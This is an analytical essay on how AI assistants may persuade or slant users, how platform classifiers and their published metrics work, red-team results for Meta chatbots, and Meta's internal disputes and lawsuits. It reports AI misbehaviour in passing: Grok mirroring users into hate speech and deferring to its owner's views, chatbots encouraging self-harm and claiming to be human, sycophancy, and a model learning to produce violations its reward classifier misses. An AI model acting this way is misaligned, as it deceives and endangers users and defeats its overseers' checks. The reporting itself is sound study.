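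People may also listen more readily to a chatbot than to an opponent. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites 2025 research in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot, because they thought it less biased and less intent on persuading them. There was preliminary evidence that such messages reduced hostility to the other side. The same trust would also make people more likely to believe a chatbot that was wrong.

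Two experiments from 2026 support similar conclusions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Democrats and Republicans talked with GPT-4.1 chatbots that had an assigned party and position, and the title states the main result. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with another person. The paper suggests that a chatbot that disagrees may lead people to reconsider, while one that agrees may make the later discussion more harmonious. It also proposes that arguing with an opposing view works better than just seeing it in a feed.

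In all these cases the researchers decided what the chatbot should argue. GPT-4 Turbo challenged conspiracy theories because they instructed it to. In the number puzzle, an uninstructed chatbot mostly went along with people's guesses. The puzzle is therefore better evidence of how an assistant behaves by default, while the other experiments show what one could do for its users.

Tailoring may also matter less than it seems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Adapting the argument to facts about the person added less than one percentage point to its effect. Including more information in the reply helped much more, but the more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. So an assistant is unlikely to persuade you with an argument that works only on you, but it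 can persuade by making many claims and choosing which ones to include.

### One slant for everyone

An assistant can also mislead people without any personalisation, by giving all its users the same slant. Grok provided several examples in 2025.

In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

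By early July, the published prompt instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI apologised and blamed a different change, made to code outside the model. That change was live for 16 hours and added old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to "keep it engaging". xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech.

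If xAI's explanation is right, the July failure was partly a case of personalised agreement. An instruction meant to raise engagement made the assistant mirror the people it was talking to, some of whom were extremists. The first two failures were different because someone at the company had written a political line into the prompt. Outsiders can't fully check any of these accounts.

Grok 4, which came out the same week, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. xAI explained that the model identified xAI as its maker and tried to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt again. This kind of slant could arise without anyone asking for it.

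People noticed these failures quickly because they were crude and many were public. A mild slant in private answers would be harder to spot, and might still matter. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with the help of an AI tool that favoured one side of an issue. Their texts leaned toward that side, and so did their opinions afterwards.

Small shifts in opinion add up when they are all in the same direction. Suppose that opinion on some question is evenly split and follows a bell curve. An assistant that moves everyone by 0.12 SD, the size of the shift on X, raises support from 50% to about 55%, while one that moves each side 0.12 SD further in its own direction leaves it at 50%. A company that tests only for polarisation would notice the second assistant but miss the first.

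Competition between assistants might limit a shared slant, but it could also split the public between them. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) studies this using simulated users and survey data. If conservatives and liberals choose different assistants, and each company trains on its own users' feedback, the models can drift apart. Each person would then share a bubble with everyone who picked the same product, even if no assistant had a memory.

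### Which version carries over

The case for the claim about dislike is the weakest. On X, the cause was exposure to hostile posts, and an assistant doesn't normally fill its answers with insults about the other party. It could start doing so if its training rewarded provocation, or if it copied its users' tone as Grok did. An AI character with a partisan persona would be the most obvious system to test for this effect.

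The original claim that personalisation narrows what people see also applies to assistants, but in a different form. Feeds narrowed people's sources less than many feared, partly because friends and followed accounts kept supplying other material. No friends or followed accounts add to an assistant's answers, which can mention both sides of a question and still use the examples, framing and level of doubt that suit the user. Jain and colleagues found some of this tailoring in political explanations, though only when the model had accurate information about the user's views.

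Whether this changes beliefs is less certain, but the number puzzle gives a more specific reason to expect it than the feed experiments do. People are likely to become surer of what they already think, whether or not their views become more extreme. Researchers should therefore use surveys to measure people's confidence as well as their positions, since positions alone would not show this effect.

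A platform could test whether memory changes its assistant's answers by asking the same factual question with a liberal's memory profile, a conservative's and none. The tone might reasonably differ, but the main facts and the strongest objections should not. To find out whether memory changes people's views, the platform should switch the feature on for a random group of new users and follow them for months. The results from X suggest that switching it off for existing users could show no effect, even if memory had already changed their views.

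## Classifiers that enforce the rules

The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used to hide hostile posts on X was a small enforcement system, with a written definition of hostility, a model to detect it, a threshold and an action. Platforms apply their rules to billions of posts in much the same way, and can filter conversations with their assistants similarly.

### From a policy to an action

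A policy against hate speech starts as several pages of prose. To turn it into a classifier, a company has reviewers apply the policy to examples and label each one as a violation or not. The classifier trains on these labels, so it learns the policy as the reviewers understood it, including their mistakes. Reviewers also disagree with each other. When Meta checks the accuracy of its removals, it may have two people label each item and a third break ties, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025).

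The model estimates the probability that each new post breaks the rule, and a separate program decides what to do. According to Meta (2022), this program can delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer, whose decision then helps train the model. The models are very good at recognising copies of something they have seen before, but they have more trouble with small changes of wording, such as two altered words that make a false headline true.

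The choice of threshold depends on how bad the company considers each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, h the harm of leaving up a post that does, and c the cost of removing one that doesn't. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × h, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Removal is therefore the better choice when

p > c / (c + h)

If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the company should remove only posts it is more than 90% sure about. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal, as it might be for images of child abuse, the threshold falls to 1%. Milder actions do less damage when they are wrong, so they can have lower thresholds. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) explained that Facebook demoted some posts it was not confident enough to delete. He argued that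 a lower bar for deletion would hurt people who were describing or condemning hate speech.

Detecting violations achieves little if the platform's response is weak. Reuters found that Meta internally estimated it showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. Among other responses, Meta charged advertisers it suspected more, according to the coverage collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A higher price may deter some scammers, but Meta earns more from each ad the others buy.

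### What the published figures measure

Suppose people post 10,000 items that break a rule. The platform's software finds and removes 291 of them, and reviewers remove another 9 after users report them. The platform can describe the result in two ways:

proactive rate = removals found before any user report ÷ all removals = 291 ÷ 300 = 97%

recall = violations removed ÷ all violations = 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%

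The platform could truthfully announce that its technology finds 97% of the hate speech it removes, while 97% of the hate speech stays up.

The proactive rate even rises when the company acts on fewer user reports. If reviewers had acted on 100 reports instead of 9, more violating posts would have been removed, but the rate would have been only 74%. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) acknowledges that the figure does not reflect violations the company missed altogether, or how many people saw a post before the company found it. Companies still cite such figures as evidence that their systems work. In July 2026 a TikTok executive told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that the company had removed 98% of content proactively in Australia in the first quarter, according to the news site Information Age.

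Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, is more informative because it weights each violating post by how often it is seen. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) explains that Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling the content people saw and sending the sample to reviewers in different languages and regions. The first estimate for hate speech, for the summer of 2020, was 0.10%, or ten views in every 10,000.

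Precision, the share of removals that were correct, measures the opposite kind of mistake. Meta also estimates the number of mistaken removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* defines this count by combining precision with the number of removals. At 90% precision, a million removals include 100,000 mistakes.

### Facebook's estimates of what it caught

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal obtained internal Facebook documents containing staff estimates of something close to recall. According to Fox Business' version of the Journal's report, *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that the posts Facebook's automated systems took down accounted for 2% of hate-speech views. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content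 that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

In 2019, Facebook also cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The documents show that these changes made the technology look more successful in the company's public statistics.

Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. By then, Facebook found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure, but he conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He wanted people to judge Facebook by the prevalence of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. He also objected that removal was only one of Facebook's tools, since it also demoted content and refused to recommend groups that often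 broke the rules.

This is a reasonable defence of demotion, since a hateful post that hardly anyone sees does less harm. But low prevalence is weak evidence that enforcement works, because prevalence also depends on how much hate people post and what the ranker selects. Taken at face value, the internal estimates imply that removal made little difference. If the removed posts accounted for 4% of hate-speech views and the remaining hate speech made up 0.05% of everything people saw, prevalence without any automated removal would have been about 0.052%. The real effect was probably larger, since some of the removed posts would have spread further.

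### Fewer removals after January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would aim its automated filters at illegal and high-severity violations, and wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying the filters would also need "much higher confidence" before they took anything down. He admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff", but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts. At the same time, Meta loosened its rules on what people may say about immigrants and LGBTQ people.

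Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

Some of that improvement comes from removing less, as Social Media Today and the digital rights group SMEX both pointed out. If a company cuts its removals from 100 to 25 and 15% are still wrong, its mistakes fall by 75% without any gain in accuracy. Accuracy also seems to have improved a little. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80–90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, and by mid-2026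 both were a little over 90%.

Facebook removed about 5.8 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. Instagram's removals fell from 7.4 million to 2 million over the same period. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told the royal commission that he did not know whether the switch to user reports explained the whole decline.

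Yet Meta's estimate of how much hate speech people see barely changed. Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that this could happen only if Meta had been removing huge amounts of material that nobody would have seen, or if its measure is faulty. The leaked estimates make the first explanation quite plausible. If removals still accounted for only about 4% of hate-speech views, ending four-fifths of them would raise prevalence by about 3%. According to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*, Good put hateful conduct at roughly 0.02% of content. A 3% rise would take that to just under 0.021%, which still rounds to 0.02%.

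A second possible explanation is that Meta measures prevalence against its current rules. A post about immigrants that broke the old rules but complies with the new ones no longer counts, however many people see it.

The institute also objects that tiny percentages hide large numbers. It calculates that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hateful material about 577,000 times a year, or nearly six times each. (It puts the total for Facebook's three billion users at 5.8 billion views, but at the Australian rate it would be about 17 billion.)

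The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose much more.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
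| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Meta also attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The share has roughly tripled, and the policy change is one of several causes. The third-quarter figure shows that better training for the people who label samples can change the measure even when what users see stays the same.

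Averages can also miss a large increase in abuse aimed at a small group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, from the six months before and the six months after the change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to the AFP report in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). American politics also changed in those months, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes. But whatever the cause, threats against 100 people could increase this much without affecting a figure that covers everything Facebook users see.

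### Better classifiers

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas a better model can reduce both. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that new systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Meta chose which early results to publish, but its regular statistics also show signs of an effect. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year.

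Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company will also use AI to help measure prevalence. This should make larger samples affordable, but the model that removes posts and the model that checks for missed ones could miss the same posts, which would then be left out of the statistics. Having people label a random part of the sample would guard against this.

### When violations are rare

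A classifier can perform very well in testing and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones.

true flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

false flags: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

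precision: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

Eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If only 100 conversations in the million were harmful, precision would drop below 1%. To reach 90% precision in the original example without losing recall, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

Facebook achieves high precision on rare violations partly by acting only when its systems are very confident, which lowers recall. This helps explain how nine in ten automated removals can be correct while most of the hate speech stays up.

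A second check is often a better solution. Suppose a slower and more careful model reads the 10,890 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the true flags and rejects 95% of the false ones. That leaves 810 true flags and about 500 false ones, so precision rises to 62% while recall falls to 81%. The slower model reads only about 1% of all conversations. The benefit shrinks if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

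Acceptable precision depends on the action a flag triggers. If the assistant adds a helpline number to its reply, 9,990 people see a line they did not need, and most will not mind much. But 8% precision is indefensible if the company closes the account or calls the police.

Long conversations add another difficulty, because a filter that checks every turn has many chances to make a mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per turn, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless 40-turn conversation is

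1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 = 18%

In a ten-turn conversation it is about 5%. To keep it down to 1% over 40 turns, the company would need to cut the rate per turn to 0.025%, one-twentieth of the original.

This calculation treats each turn as independent, but real false alarms cluster. Someone writing a murder mystery with an AI character may set off the filter repeatedly, while someone planning meals never does. Clustering lowers the share of conversations the filter interrupts, but it concentrates the interruptions on certain people, many of whom are doing something legitimate.

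### Filtering an assistant

In some ways an assistant is easier to moderate than a feed. The company can check a reply before anyone reads it and have the model write another if it breaks the rules, which adds a short delay. On a feed, many people may see a post before a classifier or a user flags it.

The company can also retrain the assistant. Facebook can delete a hateful post or ban its author, but it can't make the author write kinder posts. If reviewers confirm that an assistant has encouraged an eating disorder, the company can train it on their labels, and the correction reaches every user at once. Retraining can go wrong if the classifier supplies the reward, because the assistant may learn to produce the violations that the classifier misses. The booking model that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when they filtered its lies out of the training data.

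An assistant is also harder to police because harm can build up over many turns that each look innocent, whereas a post usually contains the whole violation. One question about calories is ordinary, but thirty from a teenager who has mentioned skipping meals are cause for concern. Even an accurate filter will miss this pattern if it reads one message at a time. A filter that reads the whole conversation costs more to run, and if the assistant has a memory, the pattern may stretch over several weeks of chats.

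The biggest loss in a private chat is user reports. Suppose each person who sees a violating post has a 0.2% chance of reporting it. If 1,000 people see the post, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. If the same words appear in a private chat, only one person sees them, so the chance is 0.2%. Even that may be too high, because people rarely report a chatbot they like, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies higher than critical ones.

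A platform also can't use audience size to decide which private conversations to check, because only one person sees each of them. TikTok told the royal commission that it does this with videos, reviewing them further as more people watch, which directs its effort to the content that could do most harm.

Meta's 2025 policy of waiting for reports on less serious violations is therefore a poor model for assistants. Good acknowledged that even on the feed, Meta may fail to remove some content because nobody reports it. In a chat, this would usually happen. A company that wants to know how often its assistant breaks the rules has to label a random sample of conversations, as Facebook does with views. People or models would have to read private conversations to do this, and the sample can't include incognito chats.

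### The June 2025 tests

Developers can provoke violations before launch rather than wait for them. In red teaming, testers play difficult users and count how often the system breaks its rules. Results from one such exercise at Meta became public in February 2026, in a trial in New Mexico. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children. *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (Poritz, 2026) reported that Meta's lawyer told the jury the company had repeatedly warned people that harmful content gets past its safeguards.

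Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who appeared as an expert witness, presented a Meta report dated 6 June 2025. The first version of the news story, Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, gave these results:

| Category | Share of tests in which the chatbot failed |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
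| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy said that, given how severe some of these conversations were, he would not want anyone under 18 exposed to them. The first version of the story linked the figures to AI Studio, which was already open to the public. The story changed after Meta replied, and the later headline, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), shows that the tested chatbot had not shipped. So the 66.8% is not a failure rate for Meta AI or for the characters teenagers were using at the time.

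The failure rate in red-team tests also doesn't measure how often a product fails in ordinary conversations, because red teamers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. It is closer to a miss rate on hard cases than to prevalence. A product that failed two-thirds of such tests might fail in one real conversation in 100,000, or in far more if many of its users were children looking for romance. The tests also counted only one kind of mistake, so a chatbot could pass all of them by refusing everything. A company therefore needs to read the results alongside its rate of false refusals, the figure that fell as Meta trained its characters for engagement.

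If Meta held the chatbot back because of these results, the testing worked as intended. McCoy himself said that such testing "should definitely" happen before a product's public release. The evidence about the chatbots Meta had already released is worse in one respect, because real teenagers could use them. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested the version of Meta AI open to users as young as 13 and found that the chatbots readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and misled teenagers by claiming to be real. It advised that nobody under 18 use them. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

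### When the written rule is wrong

None of these measures addresses whether the rule itself is right. In August 2025 Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The standards, which senior staff had approved, allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

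A classifier that learned these standards perfectly would have allowed such conversations and still had 100% precision and recall. If Meta's red teamers scored replies against the same document two months earlier, they would have passed a romantic reply to a child.

Several of the other rules seem to have been easy to apply but poorly matched to the harm. Meta AI could not give definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend", yet it could produce false medical information. It could also write an article accusing a living member of the British royal family of having a sexually transmitted infection, if it added a disclaimer saying this was untrue. Reviewers can check for a phrase or a disclaimer in seconds and will usually agree, so rules like these produce consistent labels. But the rules are proxies for harm, and like other proxies, they can be satisfied without preventing it.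 An article with a disclaimer follows the rule even if readers pass it on without the disclaimer.

The document also banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, so Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow this. She pointed out that producing such material differs morally and technically from letting a user post it, although the law has not settled the question.

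Her distinction affects the threshold. Facebook argues for removing less because removal can silence innocent people, but a company that blocks its own chatbot's paragraph silences nobody. The user loses an answer, which can be serious if they were asking for help, but the chatbot can often offer something else instead. Under the standards, for example, if someone asked for a picture of a topless Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, Meta AI could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. For an assistant, then, c in the threshold formula is usually lower than for a feed, so the company can act on weaker evidence.

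The document states that its standards do not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies. That qualification is fair for a minimum standard applied to a single reply. It gives less protection in training, where a rule that permits flirting does not discourage it and a reward for keeping people talking may encourage it.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them, but did not revise the other passages Reuters had raised. If Stone is right, Meta had two conflicting sets of rules, and the staff and contractors who trained its chatbots were working from the wrong one.

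Facebook's Community Standards are public, so people could object to the January 2025 changes as soon as Meta made them. The chatbot standards were internal, and outsiders learned about them only from a leak. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version.

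## Integrity teams and launch decisions

Senior staff at Meta had approved the chatbot standards that the company later called erroneous, so a better classifier would not have prevented that failure. Platforms employ integrity teams to catch such mistakes and reduce the harm done through a product. These teams often know about a problem years before the public does. Whether the company fixes it depends on who can block a launch, what evidence they need, and which measure the company weighs that evidence against.

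### A typical dispute

At Facebook, an integrity team could propose and test a change to the ranker, but it generally needed other people's agreement to launch it. The feed's managers and the public policy department, which also dealt with politicians, had a say, and Zuckerberg settled the hardest cases.

The statistics of A/B tests put the integrity team at a disadvantage. Suppose its change would cut sessions by 1% and prevent a tenth of some serious harm, such as blackmail, that happens to one user in 10,000 during the test. If the spread in sessions is about as large as the average, the usual rule of thumb gives 16 × (1/0.01)², or 160,000 people per group, to detect the lost sessions. For a rare event with probability p, σ² is very close to p, so detecting the reduction in harm takes

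16 × p ÷ (0.1 × p)² = 1,600 ÷ p = 16 million people per group

The drop in sessions is therefore a hundred times easier to detect than the reduction in harm, even if the company hears about every case of harm and all of it happens before the test ends. After a test of ordinary size, an engineer could truthfully report a statistically significant drop in sessions and no statistically significant evidence that the change helps anyone.

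When a launch is meant to increase engagement, its benefit is easier to detect than its harm. Suppose one raises sessions by 0.15% and the same harm by 1%. Detecting the extra harm would take 1.6 billion people in each group, so no test will detect it. After twenty such launches, sessions are up 3% and harm is up 22%, an increase that nobody approved. The company could detect this increase by keeping about 3.3 million people on the original version throughout. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified against Meta, said he had found that very short experiments were the common practice at the company, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He suggested measuring value over the long run instead.

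One Facebook experiment followed this pattern closely. The company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and used it to demote posts that people would probably call bad. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that people then saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a weaker demotion, which did not reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it.

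Another proposal would have reduced the reach of posts favoured by hyperactive users, who tended to be more partisan. According to a Wall Street Journal report from May 2020, Joel Kaplan, then a senior policy executive, argued that this would be unfair to some of the platform's keenest users. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weight by 80%. Both changes went ahead in a weaker form, so a count of approved safety projects would make the integrity teams look more successful than they were.

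### Proposed fixes to the 2018 change

Facebook's data scientists also tried to fix the 2018 ranking change, which gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. One idea was to stop boosting posts that the ranker predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests on civic and health information, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

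Hagey and Horwitz reported that Anna Stepanov, who led one of the teams, asked Zuckerberg that April to extend it to other subjects. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the metric behind the 2018 change.

Facebook's surveys had already given reasons to doubt the metric, and the proposed fix was meant to correct one of its faults. Zuckerberg's condition made sense if the metric measured what was good for users, since a fix that lowered it would then harm them. But a company that judges every correction by the faulty measure will mostly approve corrections that change little.

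### The 2020 election and the civic integrity team

Facebook was willing to act without waiting for proof in an emergency. Around the 2020 election, it introduced temporary "break-glass" measures against false claims of voter fraud. One measure gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep it, but Guy Rosen, the integrity chief, told The New York Times that Facebook had never planned to make these changes permanent.

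Facebook had switched off many of the measures by 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, and it turned some back on that day. Nobody can tell whether leaving them in place would have made a difference. Facebook said that the people who attacked the Capitol were responsible, and that it had withdrawn the measures gradually while watching for signs of trouble. It made some of the measures permanent. For example, it no longer recommends political groups.

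In early December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team and moved its members elsewhere. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later leaked the internal documents, said on *60 Minutes* that this was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough in safety. Rosen replied that Facebook had not disbanded the team but had merged it into a larger integrity group, so that its work on elections could help with other problems, such as health misinformation.

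Both accounts could be right. A company that breaks up a separate integrity team can keep every specialist and still weaken them, because they lose a leader who can take disputes to top executives. But specialists who sit with the engineers can influence a product earlier. There is no public evidence on which effect was larger.

Facebook also applied some of its rules differently to prominent people. Under a programme called cross-check, their posts got an extra review before Facebook could remove them. Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021 that the programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020, that some of them were effectively immune from enforcement, and that much of the promised review never took place. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. Facebook's moderators could not remove the pictures for more than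 a day, and the pictures drew 56 million views.

Facebook said cross-check existed to prevent mistakes with posts that needed more understanding. That is a legitimate aim, since wrongly deleting a president's post does more damage than wrongly deleting most people's. But an internal review in 2019 had already called the practice a breach of trust. In December 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, concluded that the programme served business interests more than Meta had claimed. It also found that reviews took more than five days on average, and that the posts stayed up during that time.

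### Safety tools that few people used

Meta said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Its integrity teams reduced the reach of false posts about health and politics, and they probably deserve some of the credit for the fall in hate speech that Facebook reported.

Testimony in a federal trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 described a dispute at Instagram that ended partly in the safety team's favour. MLex (2026) reported on an internal chat from July 2023 among staff working on teenagers' well-being, who were preparing slides for Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and its head of product. Company lawyers were removing figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult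 rate. One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify.

Mosseri said he had not known about this and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design who took part in the chat, testified that the team put the data back later in the presentation. He said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024.

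The same trial revealed why earlier tools had done so little. Meta had made them optional and limited how often it told teenagers about them, partly "to minimize ecosystem impact". Only 33% of teenagers knew about Take a Break and 44% about Quiet Time. A 2023 Meta document described the approach as ineffective at reducing problematic use. A tool that hardly anyone turns on can't do much good, but it is easy to launch because it can't reduce engagement much.

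### Who decided about the AI companions

Meta's safety staff had a similar dispute over its AI characters in early 2024. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained their messages for his lawsuit against the company, and the messages became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) is the original news report on the filing.

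In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market to adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating them, because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

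The evidence about Zuckerberg is mixed and indirect. In February, an employee relayed that he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to frame the issue around choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, one employee told another that safety staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI product's managers had refused, calling it a "Mark decision".

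| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Zuckerberg drove Meta to reject its safety staff's recommendations | The state's allegation |
| Sinha and Davis objected to underage romantic characters for adults | Their own messages |
| Zuckerberg wanted looser limits than proposed | A summary of a meeting |
| Zuckerberg wanted some protections for minors | An employee's message relaying his view |
| Zuckerberg rejected parental controls | Messages between two employees |

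Reuters noted that Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users. This is a fair point about explicit conversations and about adults seeking underage characters, but it doesn't address the claim about parental controls or explain why staff were working in March on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

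The dispute seems to have followed a familiar pattern, in which safety staff advised, product managers resisted, and a decision attributed to Zuckerberg ended the argument. But the messages that Reuters described contain no A/B test or forecast of lost engagement, though Meta may have had such figures. The reasons attributed to Zuckerberg concern free choice. The case is therefore good evidence that safety staff lacked a veto, but not that they were overruled because of retention figures.

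Meta restricted teenagers' access to its AI characters only after outside pressure followed the internal objections. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role play with users of any age, and in August Reuters published the internal standards. Senator Ed Markey, who had warned Meta in 2023 that it was "rushing out a product prematurely", wrote again, urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots. In October Meta announced parental controls for AI characters. In January 2026, two years after Sinha's message and days before the New Mexico trial began, it said it was removing teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use Meta AI. The timing suggests that publicity and the lawsuit mattered, but Meta presented the suspension as a step toward a better product.

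### What the courts found

The lawsuits of 2026 are mainly about feeds, but people may cite the verdicts as proof of what AI companions do to children.

| Case | Result | Main subject | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March | $6 million from Meta and YouTube | Addictive design | Not the issue |
| New Mexico jury, March | $375 million | Misleading claims about safety for the young | Minor part of the evidence |
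| New Mexico judge, August | $567 million and a five-year decree | Harm to young people's mental health and safety | One short finding, with specific orders |
| Oakland, August | About $17 billion settlement | Addictive design and children's data | None in the reported terms |
| Second New Mexico case, October | $25 billion | Privacy and moderation on Facebook | Not the issue |

In the first New Mexico case, the jury had to estimate how many people under 18 would have stayed off the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. It settled on 75,000 violations, at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. This finding concerns what Meta told people and doesn't establish how much any feature harmed them.

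Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered harm in the second phase, without a jury. He found that Meta had designed its features to maximise engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that the company's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public's health or safety. The evidence included a 2023 Meta research presentation that described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms", and a 2019 internal test in which teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to people it classed as groomers.

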